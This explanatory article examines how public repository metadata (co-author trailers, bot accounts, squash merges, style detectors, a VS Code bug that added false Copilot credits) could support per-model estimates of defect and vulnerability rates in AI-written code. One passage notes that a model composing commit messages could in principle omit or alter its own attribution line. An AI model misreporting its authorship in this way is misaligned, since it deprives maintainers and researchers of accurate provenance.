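# Measuring the Safety of AI-Written Code by Model from Public Repository Metadata

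## What a code repository records about the AI that helped write it

Programmers who use AI coding tools often leave a public record of it. Most open-source software is stored in online repositories, which hold a project's files and the history of every change to them. Many AI tools add a line to that history when they help with a change. Most of these lines name only the tool the developer used, but some also name the model, which is the specific AI system and version running inside the tool. Information about who or what produced a change is called provenance metadata.

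The same histories show later bug fixes, and public databases list security flaws. A researcher could try to combine these records to estimate how often each model's code is defective, open to attack, or copied from its training data. The estimates would describe models in ordinary use, where people choose the tasks and edit the output. Their accuracy would depend first on what the coding tools record.

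### Commits, trailers and merges

Git, the program that keeps most of these histories, stores each one as a series of commits. A commit is one recorded change to the project's files, with an author, a date and a message. The commit below is invented but follows git's display format. It ends with the line that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, adds by default when it runs the model Claude Sonnet 5.

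```
commit 4f2c9e1
Author: Dana Reyes <dana@example.org>
Date:   Tue Nov 17 10:42:08 2026 +0000

    Reject empty passwords at login

    The form accepted a blank password for new accounts.
    Check the length before comparing.

    Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The first line is a shortened form of the commit's identifier, which git computes from the contents of the change and its history. The author line holds a name and an email address, which git copies from the settings on the developer's computer without checking them. Git also stores a committer, the person or program that recorded the change, but this view omits it. The committer is usually the same as the author. The message follows the date and has a one-line subject and a body that explains the change.

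The last line is a trailer, a "Key: value" line at the end of a commit message. Its form comes from human collaboration, and Microsoft's guidance for developers compares crediting AI agents to pair programming, in which two people write code together and share the credit. In the example, the value names a model and gives an address at Anthropic. The trailer doesn't show which of the changed lines the model wrote, or whether Dana Reyes rewrote any of them.

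In larger projects, developers usually propose changes before they take effect. On GitHub, the best-known repository host, the proposal is called a pull request and consists of a set of commits that other people can read, comment on and send back for more work. If they accept it, someone merges it into the project's main history. An ordinary merge keeps every commit and its message, but a squash merge combines the commits into one with a new message, which may not include the trailers from the old messages.

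### The kinds of trace

A tag is any trailer, bot account name or standard phrase that marks a change as made with AI. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for tags and sorted the tags by where they appear.

Some coding agents commit under their own accounts, including Devin, which runs on its maker's servers, and the cloud version of GitHub's Copilot. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each such commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as the co-author, and includes a trailer that links to a log of the session. Claude Code by default lists the human as author and the AI as co-author, so a search for AI tools in the co-author field would find its commits but miss Copilot's. Copilot's cloud agent now also signs its commits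 cryptographically. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) presents the signature as assurance that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since, which an ordinary trailer can't provide because anyone can type one.

Trailers and standard phrases both appear in the commit message. Replit, an online programming service, automatically commits code with the words "Generated by Replit". Khosravani and Mockus count such phrases and co-author trailers together as message signatures. Aider, an open-source terminal tool, instead adds the suffix "(aider)" to the developer's name in the author line.

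The weakest trace is a configuration file. Developers save standing instructions for a tool in files such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `copilot-instructions.md`, and these stay in the repository. They are evidence that somebody on the project set the tool up, but they don't show which commits are the tool's work. They therefore can't be used to calculate a rate, but they can help researchers find projects where untagged AI code is likely.

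A developer can also change the kind of trace a tool leaves. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (Tietze, 2025) gives settings that switch off Claude Code's co-author trailer and enter "Claude Code" as both author and committer. This arguably records more honestly who typed the code, but it loses the model's name. Some projects ask contributors to add a disclosure tag themselves. The tag in the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* has fields for the tool and the model version.

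### What the main tools write

The defaults matter more than the options, since most people never change them. Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists the defaults for Claude Code, and GitHub's *Change settings* lists those for Copilot's command-line version. Cursor's documentation covers the agent in its code editor, and a staff reply in the 2026 forum thread *Commit attribution opt-out ignored* gives details of the cloud version. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026), on an independent developer's site, describes a co-author trailer that the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has added since early 2026. The entries for Devin, Aider and Google's tools are based on what Khosravani and Mockus found in repository data ending in April 2026.

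| Tool | Default trace | Who writes it | What it names | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Co-author trailer on commits; standard phrase in pull requests | The model, from wording the tool supplies | Model and version in commits; tool in pull requests | Anthropic |
| Copilot, cloud agent | Copilot as author, human as co-author, link to session log | GitHub's service | Tool | GitHub |
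| Copilot, command line | Co-author trailer, which a setting controls | The tool | Tool | GitHub |
| Copilot, inside an editor | A convention for each team to choose | The developer | Whatever the team decides | Microsoft |
| Cursor, editor and command line | "Made with Cursor" trailer and pull request footer | The tool | Tool | Cursor |
| Cursor, cloud agent | Cursor Agent as author, human as co-author | Cursor's service | Tool | *Commit attribution opt-out ignored* |
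| Codex, command line | Co-author trailer | The tool | Tool, unless the user adds the model | Vaughan |
| Devin | Its own account | Devin's service | Tool | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Jules (Google) | Its own identity | Google's service | Tool | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Gemini (Google) | `GEMINI.md` configuration file | The developer | Tool, for the project as a whole | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Aider | "(aider)" after the author's name | Aider or its user | Tool | Khosravani and Mockus |

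Only Claude Code puts the model's name into commits by default, which seriously limits measuring models this way. Default tags can support comparisons between Claude versions or between tools. But comparing a Claude model with an OpenAI model, for example, requires tags that developers have configured or typed themselves, and those developers may not be typical users.

The third column also matters because a model that composes the commit message can in principle omit or alter the attribution line. Claude Code gives the model instructions for writing commit messages, under which a user's own rules about attribution normally take priority. Cursor seems to work differently. In the forum thread *Cursor CLI ignores attribution config settings*, a user reported that the footer appeared even though, according to the agent, it had not added one. The user inferred that the program was inserting it.

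A search for even a single tool's tags has to cover several wordings. According to a staff reply in *Fix auto commit ammend of cursor to match Linux kernel recommendations*, another thread on Cursor's forum, the editor and command line add "Made-with: Cursor" and cloud agents add "Co-authored-by: Cursor", which differs slightly from the account in the table. Cursor's editor, its command-line program and its agent inside other companies' editors each have a separate opt-out, according to a reply in *Attribution settings not working*, so one developer may leave tags on only part of a day's work.

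### The tool and the model

A tool's name can be mistaken for a model's. Cursor is a tool, and the user who reported the footer was running a model called Composer 2 inside it; the default trailer would have been the same with any other model. In Crush, a coding agent for the terminal, one option determines whether the trailer names the model. The default trailer credits "Crush", while an alternative style, described in the code change *feat(config): add trailer_style/deprecate coauthor*, adds the model's name. Amolith, the developer who proposed the option in *feat(config): add trailer_style option*, used the alternative style on the proposal itself, signing off with "Assisted-by: Claude Sonnet 4.5 via Crush". A researcher can tell from that line that an Anthropic model did the work inside somebody else's tool, whereas the default trailer would have omitted the model.

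Claude Code's trailer is the most informative of the defaults, but it does not always identify the model version. Under Anthropic's rule, the trailer names the model in use when the commit is made. If the tool recognises a Claude model but cannot confirm the version, it writes "Claude" alone. If it cannot match the model to any Claude model, for instance because the user has connected another company's model, it writes "Claude Code". A careful study would classify both as unknown versions and would not count the second as Anthropic's model.

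The model in use at the time of the commit may also not have written the code. A developer can switch models mid-session. Users can also list up to three backup models, which take over when the main model is overloaded, but only for the rest of that turn. Claude Code can also hand parts of a job to subagents, secondary agents that may run a different model. The trailer names the subagent's model if the subagent makes the commit. This implies that when a subagent writes the code and the main agent commits it, the main agent's model gets the credit. The public record doesn't show how often any of this happens, but it probably matters most for large commits, which combine hours of work.

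Changes to the documentation also complicate comparisons between periods. In June 2026 Anthropic described the name as that of the session's active model and did not mention the rules for subagents and unrecognised models.

### Three rates and their denominators

A defect is an error in code that makes a program behave wrongly. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit, and the publicly numbered ones are known as CVEs. Regurgitation is output that reproduces a passage of the model's training data word for word or nearly so. For each of them, the quantity sought for a model *m* has the same form:

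rate(*m*) = events traced to *m* ÷ exposure of *m*

The events are the defects or vulnerabilities that the model's changes introduced, or the copied passages they contain. Exposure is the amount of the model's code that could have failed, and how it is counted can determine the result.

A comparison of defect rates can change depending on whether defects are counted per commit or per line. Khosravani and Mockus compared 41 commits by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with 58 human commits from the same projects. The median agent commit added 52 lines and the median human commit added 28. If both groups had a hypothetical rate of one defect in every 50 commits, they would look equally safe per commit. But if every commit were of median size, the agent would have 0.38 defects per thousand added lines and the humans 0.71, making the agent look nearly twice as safe. Dividing by the actual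 total number of lines would make the agent look about eight times as safe, because its mean commit was 8.1 times as long as the mean human one. That difference was due to extreme cases, including a single commit of 143,802 lines. A commit that size probably consists mostly of data or machine-generated files, which is a reason to exclude such files before counting lines.

Pull requests can turn a ranking upside down. Khosravani and Mockus set their own commit counts beside AIDev, a separate dataset of pull requests by AI agents. Codex had 814,522 pull requests and 843 identifiable commits; Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Their explanation is that Codex's work mostly arrived through squash merges, which erased its tags, while Claude Code's went in as direct commits. Now imagine a hundred known defects for each tool:

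| Tool | Defects per 1,000 pull requests | Defects per 1,000 commits |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.12 | 119 |
| Claude Code | 19 | 0.12 |

Codex is about 160 times better by the first measure and 1,000 times worse by the second. The two datasets cover somewhat different periods, but no adjustment for dates would make the comparison valid, because the events and the exposure have to come from the same channel.

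The remaining choice is whether to adjust for time in use, which may matter most for vulnerabilities because they can go undiscovered for years. Suppose two models each have a million lines of code in public projects, and the older model's code has been in use for eighteen months and the newer one's for three. If people find one defect per million lines per month in both, the older model will have 18 known defects and the newer one 3. The newer model will look six times safer per line, even though both have the same defect rate per line per month in use. This correction assumes that people use and inspect both bodies of code equally, but a repository's history doesn't record how many people run the software.

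Researchers don't have to wait as long to study regurgitation, because the copied text is present from the start, but it is harder to recognise. When output from Copilot's cloud agent matches code in a public GitHub repository, the session log highlights the passage and links to the original, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). A researcher who has the commit but not the log would have to repeat the search. A match also doesn't prove that the model trained on the public code, because short, conventional passages recur in thousands of projects, and two programmers might write the same ten lines independently.

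### Whose code is it?

Even if the tags were perfect and everyone agreed on a denominator, a model's rate would still describe code that several parties had shaped.

The tool decides which files the model sees and whether it can run the project's tests. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) distinguishes older assistants, whose suggestions a developer has to read, adapt and fit in by hand, from agents that edit files, run commands, read the errors and try again. An agent that runs the tests will catch some of its own mistakes before anyone commits them. The same model would look worse in a tool that only suggests code, because it couldn't run the tests there.

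Claude Code has effort levels that control how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The lowest, "low", is for short, simple tasks, and an organisation can cap the level for all its staff. The default commit trailer doesn't record the level, so two commits tagged with the same model may involve quite different amounts of computation.

The developer also affects the code by picking the task, wording the request and deciding whether the answer is good enough. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 GitHub users over 28 months, dating each one's adoption of Claude Code by the first commit with its co-author trailer. The number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5 in the month of adoption, from an average of 0.9 beforehand. About two-thirds of the increase remained when they left out every commit that carried the trailer. They call this an association, since a person may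 well install the tool because a new project needs an unfamiliar language. Either way, people change what they work on at about the time the trailers first appear, so a developer's earlier code is a poor baseline for defect rates in the code with trailers, and a reviewer with little experience of the new language is likely to miss more defects.

The kind of work also varies with the channel. Among Devin's pull requests, 45% of those with a recognisable type added features and 27% fixed bugs. Among its direct commits, the shares were 21% and 46%. Khosravani and Mockus did not match the two samples by project, but the tool was the same in both. Repairing old code carries different risks from writing new features.

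Finally, reviewers reject some changes and ask for corrections to others, so the main history contains only changes that passed review. Strict review will therefore make any model look good. Khosravani and Mockus examined 146 genuine signatures in commit messages by hand and judged that the agent had produced the whole commit in all but seven cases. However, they relied on the commit messages and project links, which would seldom reveal a human edit made before the commit, and they recommend reading such tags as "agent-touched".

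Tests before a model's release remove most of this variation. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, an agent receives a repository and a description of a real problem and has to produce a patch that solves it. Every model can face the same problems under the same settings, and failures count even if nobody would have noticed them in practice. The evaluation ends when the patch is graded, so it leaves out the developer who asks for the wrong thing, the reviewer who catches a mistake, and the flaw that passes every test and surfaces a year later. Repository histories can include all of these, but the models are not assigned to tasks at random, and there is no list of the defects that remain unfound.

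## How much AI-written code carries a tag

Coverage is the share of all AI-written changes that carry a tag, and precision is the share of tagged changes in which the named AI really took part. Researchers can measure precision by reading a sample of the tagged changes. Coverage is much harder to measure because it depends on how many AI-written changes have no tag, and a search for tags misses those.

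### Counting tagged commits

Khosravani and Mockus ran the largest search so far. They used World of Code, a research archive that indexes repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and many smaller hosts, and left out forks, which are copies of a project that share its history. They searched snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. They found nothing from Claude Code, Codex or Cursor's agent in the earliest snapshot, so nearly all the useful evidence dates from 2025 onwards.

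In the October 2025 snapshot, a search of the author field for Anthropic's address found 28,154 Claude Code commits. Adding co-author trailers and the phrase "Generated with Claude Code" to the search raised the total to 850,157, about thirty times as many. About 6,000 of these had the address in the author field but no signature in the message, so a search of messages alone would have found more than 99% of the total. The gap was similar from December 2025 to April 2026, when the author field search found 4% of 886,122 Claude Code commits.

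The number of commits found depends as much on the wording of a search as on where it looks. The original pattern for Replit matched four commits in the October snapshot, while a corrected one, which also looked for a trailer that Replit adds, matched 312,705. A search for "codex" overcounted because it included human commits about projects and data fields of that name, and narrowing it to two exact phrases left 843. Khosravani and Mockus report no Cursor commits, but this seems to be a limit of their patterns. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, searched for the account name `cursoragent` and found 1,160 commits in only 27 repositories.

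To measure precision, Khosravani and Mockus labelled nearly 500 commits and files by hand. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Kind of trace | Precision, to October 2025 | Precision, December 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% (96–100), 92 commits | 100% (96–100), 92 commits |
| Signature in the commit message | 75% (65–83), 80 commits | 91% (83–95), 95 commits |
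| Suffix on the author's name | 79% (64–89), 38 commits | 87% (73–94), 38 commits |
| Configuration file | Not checked | 92% (81–97), 50 files |

The middle rows probably understate the precision of the common tags. The samples contained up to 30 commits for each of the main agents and eight for each of the others, so rare and badly matched patterns count for far more than they do in the archive as a whole. One pattern looked for authors with the display name "Claude", and in the earlier period all eight of its hits were wrong, mostly because the hits were people named Claude. Those eight account for every error in the author-name row for that period. Excluding Replit also changes the message row, where precision becomes 78% in the earlier period and 86% in the later one, with overlapping intervals.

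*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) got better results with a simpler search. It looked for agents' names only in the author and co-author fields, and found 48,563 commits in 1,219 repositories. The researchers read 500 of these commits and judged that all were correctly identified, which puts the true precision above 99% with reasonable confidence. A study of Claude models could likewise search only the co-author trailer and lose few commits.

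### Why coverage stays unknown

The 850,157 commits are a lower bound on the number that Claude Code helped to write. Coverage is this count divided by the true total, which is unknown because there is no list of the commits that carry no trace. The search would return the same results whether the total were one million, which would put coverage at about 85%, or ten million, which would put it under 9%.

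The overlap between author addresses and message signatures gives a poor estimate of the total number of Claude Code commits. The two lists share 21,971 commits. Capture-recapture, which estimates a population from the overlap between two incomplete lists, would put the total at about 1.08 million and coverage at 79%. But the method assumes that a commit missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. That assumption fails here because a commit made under the developer's own name with attribution switched off is missing from both.

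The archive also seems to lack many of the tagged commits. For a study of programming languages, Quispe and Xu gathered 7,786,771 commits with Claude Code's trailer, by 185,517 authors, from GitHub's public data for January 2025 to January 2026. The two later snapshots of World of Code contain 1.74 million Claude Code commits, less than a quarter as many, although they run three months longer. Some of the difference may be duplicate commits in forks. The archive is also slow to add recent work, and Khosravani and Mockus report that 15% to 46% of recent commits were missing. A gap of that size would explain a factor of two at most. Most of the remaining commits are probably in repositories that the archive doesn't hold or had not updated.

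The larger collection is also useful for studying models because Quispe and Xu recorded which Claude model each trailer named, although they used this only for description. It would be of little help in comparing vendors. The sampled developers all used Claude Code, and Claude trailers appeared on 21.7% of their commits, compared with 0.8% for the tags of seven competing tools combined.

Configuration files can point to untagged AI work, so they allow a rough check on how much of it is tagged. Khosravani and Mockus found 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file between December 2025 and April 2026, and 63.6% of them also had a tagged Claude commit. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,794 projects created after August 2025, each with at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten stars (bookmarks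 from GitHub users who like a project). About 27% of the new projects with agent files had no tagged commit, compared with 35% in an older sample of 127,670 projects.

Some of these projects may have set up an agent and never used it, which would make the untagged share look too high. The opposite error is probably larger, because a project counts as tagged if it has a single tagged commit, even if its developers removed the tags from five hundred others. Although 73% of projects with agent files have visible tags, the share of AI-written commits that carry a tag could be well below that.

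Robbes and colleagues also tried to correct for the projects they missed. Among new projects without agent files, 1,510 had tagged commits. If agent-using projects in this group have tagged commits as often as projects with agent files do, about 73% of the time, then the number that used agents is 1,510 ÷ 0.73, or about 2,062. This raises their estimate of overall adoption from 71.8% to 76.2%. That assumption may not hold, because developers who keep configuration files out of the repository may well keep tags out too.

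Visible use has also grown quickly, which complicates comparisons over time. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put the share of GitHub projects with agent traces at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025. A few months later, Robbes, Matricon and Degueule (2026) gave 22% to 29% in *Agentic Much?*, and the April 2026 run on the older sample reached 26% to 33%. More people were certainly using agents, but tools also changed their defaults during those months, so it is impossible to tell from the tags alone how much of the rise came from more use and how much from more tagging.

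### Pull requests show a different population

AIDev, the dataset mentioned earlier, counts agents' work at a different point, the pull request. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, catalogued 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 GitHub repositories, up to 1 August 2025. The dataset's fourth version has 2.7 million pull requests and runs to November 2025, according to *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), and Horikawa and colleagues used a fifth version that extends to 31 March 2026. The older release is still in use. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that that release's May 2026 update changed the metadata but added no pull requests, so a recent download date doesn't mean recent data.

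*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) describes the different ways that pull requests from the five agents enter AIDev. The table lists them with the number of pull requests for each agent and the commits that Khosravani and Mockus found in their October 2025 snapshot.

| Tool | How AIDev recognises it | Pull requests in AIDev | Tagged commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | OpenAI's platform integration | 814,522 | 843 |
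| Copilot, cloud agent | Its own account | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | `cursoragent` as committer, in most cases | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | Its own account | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | Trailer or standard phrase | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Coverage must therefore vary widely between tools. An agent that opens pull requests under its own account nearly always leaves a trace. Claude Code works under the developer's account, and if the developer switches attribution off, AIDev cannot identify its pull requests. All 458 Claude Code pull requests in the subset that Ghaleb studied contained the co-author trailer.

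Squash merges explain part of the mismatch for Codex. The two records also have few repositories in common, except for Devin. For the period that AIDev covers, Khosravani and Mockus found 7,102 repositories with Claude Code commits, 79% of which were missing from AIDev's list of Claude Code projects. Their commit search found 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev shows Codex. For Devin, it found 3,657 of the 4,747 repositories in AIDev.

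Claude Code may be nearly absent from AIDev's pull requests partly because the data was collected early. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a newer sample from 391 Java repositories, in which Claude Code had 5,387 pull requests and Codex had 7,067. Forty per cent of the agent-supported pull requests in that sample were merged in the last two months of the period. Java projects may be unusual, but the sample is enough to show that AIDev's early proportions can't be used to estimate those of late 2026.

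Each agent's share also depends on which repositories are included. Codex accounts for 87% of the pull requests in the full release of 932,791, but 65% of Ghaleb's subset, which comes from repositories with more than 100 stars. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) used a later curated table of 71,677 pull requests from six agents, and Codex accounts for half of those. A defect rate for "AI pull requests" would mostly reflect Codex in the full release and much less so in the curated table, so it could differ between the two even if no tool had changed.

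The kind of work also differs between pull requests and commits. In AIDev, 43% of the agents' pull requests added features, against 29% of the human ones. Agents that commit directly lean towards fixing bugs. Most agents appear mainly in one record, so this difference could come from either the tools or the records. To separate the two, Khosravani and Mockus compared Devin's work in both records, and found that it mostly builds features in its pull requests and mostly fixes bugs in its commits. They conclude that how people deploy an agent, and the channel in which researchers look for it, matter more than the tool.

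This is probably right, although the Devin comparison is weaker than it looks. AIDev's pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and the commits from December 2025 to April 2026, so the tool and how people use it may have changed in between. The units also differ. If Devin opens a pull request titled as a feature, with one commit that adds the feature and two that correct it after review, the work counts as one feature and no fixes by pull request, but one feature and two fixes by commit. Either way, comparing two models is unsafe if one model's code comes from pull requests and the other's from direct commits.

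### Recognising agents by their style

If researchers could identify untagged AI code from its content, they could estimate what share of AI code carries a tag and perhaps label the rest. Ghaleb and Horikawa's team each tried this on changes whose origin was known from their tags. They deleted the tags and tested whether a program could still identify the origin.

Ghaleb's system, AgenTag, predicts which agent wrote a pull request. Ghaleb worked with 33,580 pull requests by five agents and 6,618 by people. AgenTag first removes trailers, links to the tools' websites, standard templates and the tools' names. It then converts the title, description and commit messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and style, and adds 41 measurements, such as message length and how evenly a change is spread over files. A neural network learns to place pull requests by the same agent close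 together, and AgenTag assigns a new one to the agent whose average position is nearest.

Ghaleb scored the results with F1, which combines the share of identifications that were correct with the share of cases found, and is 1 for a perfect result. The average across agents, weighted by each agent's number of examples, was 0.96, but the scores varied widely: 0.98 for Codex and Copilot, 0.90 for Devin, 0.78 for Cursor and 0.56 for Claude Code. Claude Code's score was 0.45 from the text alone and 0.72 with its markers restored. Claude Code, which has the most informative default tag, was thus the hardest agent to recognise without it, although there were by far the fewest examples of its work to learn from.

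Nearly all the signal comes from how agents describe their work. On a sample more evenly balanced across agents, text alone scored 0.89 and the added code alone scored 0.59. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Codex's commit messages had a median length of 35 characters, while Claude Code's had a median of 231, excluding the trailer. These habits are easy to recognise, but one line in a configuration file can change them.

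Telling agents from people is harder across a whole repository. AgenTag reached an F1 of 0.89 on a sample with equal numbers of agent and human changes. Working from the text of the pull request, it reached 0.81 on repositories that contained both and were not in its training data. In practice, human changes far outnumber tagged agent ones. Horikawa and colleagues tested this realistic case on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established repositories. That total is close to Quispe and Xu's by coincidence, and most of these commits are by people. Agents accounted for 5.9% of the commits in the main test.

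The best detector in that test classifies commits by which words appear in the message and the code. Given one random agent commit and one random human commit, it ranked the agent's higher 86% of the time. At the chosen threshold, it found half of the agent commits, but only 33% of the commits it flagged were the agents'. Most of the difference from Ghaleb's result comes from the small share of agent commits. If agents made 5.9% of the changes, a detector that classified 89% of both groups correctly would be right in only about 34% of its flags, because its 11% error rate would apply to a much larger number of human changes.

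The 33% is complicated by the fact that Horikawa's team counted a commit as human if it had no recognised AI tag, so some of the apparent false alarms may be untagged AI code that the detector caught. They caution that masking a tag is not the same as finding undisclosed use, and that they don't know which way this biases their figures.

The detector depends on message length even more than AgenTag does. In the typical repository, the median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans. When the team compared Claude Code commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository and month, the ranking score fell to 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. With the code alone, it was 0.53. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model that is better at understanding code, did only about as well as the trained detectors on a smaller sample.

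The detectors also transfer poorly to agents they weren't trained on. When the team removed Claude Code from the training data, the word-based detector scored 0.52 on it. Another detector, which uses features such as message length and size of change, scored 0.70, but at the threshold set on the other agents it caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Performance also varied by month. A detector trained on June 2025 scored 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026 without retraining. The dip coincided with a fall in the number of Copilot messages that contained its usual template. A researcher who used such a detector to estimate coverage would have wrongly concluded that Copilot use had dropped.

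None of this work distinguishes between models. AgenTag's categories are tools, and the detectors in *Agent or Human?* distinguish only agents from people. Two Claude versions may have different habits, and a researcher could train a classifier on commits whose trailers name the version. But the instructions for writing commit messages come from the tool, and those instructions can change while the model stays the same, so a classifier would have trouble telling a new model from new instructions. The code itself matters for a safety estimate, but it has so far revealed little about which agent wrote it.

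### AI code in the human group

Researchers often compare tagged code with other code from the same projects and label the other code human. Ghaleb searched the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human and found that 334, or 5.0%, explicitly name an AI agent. Ghaleb counted only markers specific to AI tools, such as a link to an agent's session, and excluded ordinary co-author and sign-off lines because people commonly use them too. Including those lines would have roughly tripled the figure.

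Ghaleb also ran the style detector on the same group. It rated 10.5% of the pull requests as more than 50% likely to be an agent's, and 1.3% as more than 90% likely. Of that 1.3%, 39% named an agent, nearly eight times the rate in the whole group. Since the detector had no access to those names, this is good evidence that it was detecting real AI work. Ghaleb treats the 10.5% as an upper bound, which seems too confident because the detector was trained on the same faulty labels and would miss an agent that writes in a plain style.

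Sometimes it's impossible to settle whether AI wrote a change. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines without a tag. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, in a comment that more than 240 users endorsed. The contributor said that AI had only provided autocompletion. A dataset built from tags would count this change as human-written.

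The effect on a comparison is simple if untagged AI code has the same defect rate as tagged AI code. Let *a* be the true rate for AI code, *h* the true rate for human code, and *c* the share of AI code in the group labelled human. Then:

observed gap = (1 − *c*) × (*a* − *h*)

Suppose 4% of AI commits and 2% of human ones introduce a defect. If *c*, the share of the comparison group that is actually AI-written, is 5%, the measured gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.9, which hardly matters. If *c* is 30%, the gap shrinks to 1.4, and AI code looks about 1.5 times as risky as the comparison group when it is really twice as risky as human code. The 5% figure is a minimum from before August 2025, and AI use has spread a great deal since. In Horikawa's test repositories, the share of commits with Claude Code's trailer rose from 0.3% to 10.8% by August 2026, and the share of untagged AI commits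 may have risen too.

Using human code from before the assistants existed avoids this contamination, but the work itself may have changed since then. Horikawa and colleagues compared commits without AI tags from three periods in the same repositories. The median change was 16 lines in both 2020–21 and 2023–24, and 21 lines from June 2025 to August 2026. Hidden AI use or a change in the work could explain this rise, but researchers using an old baseline would attribute all of it to AI.

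A comparison between two tagged models needs no human group, so counting untagged AI code as human-written doesn't affect it. Missing tags can still distort the result if developers remove tags from one model's good or bad code more often than from the other's. Style detectors can't test for this because they don't identify which model wrote the code.

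## How tags written by tools go wrong

Tags can be wrong without anyone meaning to mislead. Software faults and ordinary settings sometimes add a tag to code that no AI wrote, which lowers precision, or remove one from AI-written code, which lowers coverage. They can also leave a tag that names the wrong tool or model. This does more harm to a comparison between models, because it moves a defect from one model's record to another's.

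### The Copilot co-author bug

The best-documented false tags came from Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. In March 2026, version 1.110 introduced the setting `git.addAICoAuthor`, which adds the trailer `Co-authored-by: Copilot <copilot@github.com>` to commits that contain AI-generated code. According to It's FOSS's *Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author*, the setting was off by default until a Microsoft product manager proposed a change in April. On 16 April, without notifying users, Microsoft changed the default to "all", so that Copilot would get credit whenever one of its features had contributed to a change, including inline completions, the short suggestions that appear as a developer types.

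The editor also credited Copilot for commits it had played no part in. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reported that the trailer appeared even when users had set `chat.disableAIFeatures` to true. heise's *WTF* reported that at least one user deleted the trailer from a commit message by hand and found it there again after publishing, so checking the message before committing did not always keep the trailer out.

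Version 1.118 narrowed the default to "chatAndAgent", according to a test by heise's editors. This setting should credit Copilot for work by the chat assistant or an agent but not for inline completions. The false credits still needed a fix. According to TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*, Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the April change, wrote that the feature "should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI" and returned the default to "off" in version 1.119 while he worked on the fix. GitHub (2026) dates versions 1.116 to 1.119 to April and early May, so the episode lasted about three weeks at most for anyone who updated promptly.

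One of the false tags is in a project of 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks. In *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, a developer reports that the editor accidentally added the Copilot trailer to a commit and asks for a corrected message. Nobody can edit a published message in place, because git computes the commit's identifier partly from the message. The project has to either rewrite its history or revert the commit and commit the same code again. If it reverts the commit, the false tag stays in the history, and a study that treats reverts as signs of trouble will count a failure against Copilot.

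Researchers can't tell which tags are false. A false trailer looks exactly like a true one, and the commit doesn't record the editor's version, so reading a sample by hand would not reveal the problem. If this trailer is the only sign of AI in a commit from 16 April onwards, the safest course is to treat the commit's origin as unknown and count it as neither Copilot's work nor human work. Commits that list Copilot as the author can stay in, because they come from the cloud agent, not the editor.

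The end of the exclusion period is less clear, since some people kept using the old versions after 1.119 came out. The weekly number of these trailers should jump in April and fall later, and a researcher could end the exclusion when the number levels off. Some false tags may appear even after that, because users who switched the setting on themselves could have received them until Vasyura's repair arrived.

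Few datasets were checked for false tags. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, searched 7,643 repositories for AI tags on the commits that public security advisories cite. Their data runs to September 2026 and their rules accept a Copilot trailer, so a few of the 57 advisories they link to Copilot could be linked wrongly. Two of the researchers checked every link by hand, but only to see whether the wording matched the rule.

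### Tags lost in merges

Squash merges can remove true tags. GitHub warns that squashing loses information about who authored the original commits, but whether a tag survives depends on the commit message GitHub proposes and on whether the person merging edits it.

If a pull request has a single commit, the default squash message is that commit's own message, including any trailer. With two or more commits, the default is the pull request's title and a list of the commits, according to GitHub's *Configuring commit squashing for pull requests*. GitHub's *New options for controlling the default commit message* (2022) describes a setting that lets projects use the pull request's title and description instead. This setting can leave a study with the tool's name but not the model's, because Claude Code's standard phrase in pull requests includes only the tool's name.

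GitLab loses different tags when it merges code. Projects can have it add co-authors to a squash message automatically, but it takes them from the author field of the original commits. A user points out in GitLab's *Include Co-authored-by lines from MR commits in squash commit message* that this misses Claude Code, which is credited in a trailer. An agent that commits under its own account would keep its credit in the same merge.

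Mergify, a service that merges pull requests automatically, can drop co-author tags. According to Mergify's *How to Change the Default Commit Message on GitHub*, its older message templates can list co-authors but leave out bots, which would probably exclude Devin's account. A newer option, described in Mergify's *Declarative commit_message_format for merge commits* (2026), allows an empty message body and includes co-author trailers only if the project asks for them. Two AI coding tools with equally good defaults can therefore have very different coverage if their users merge in different ways.

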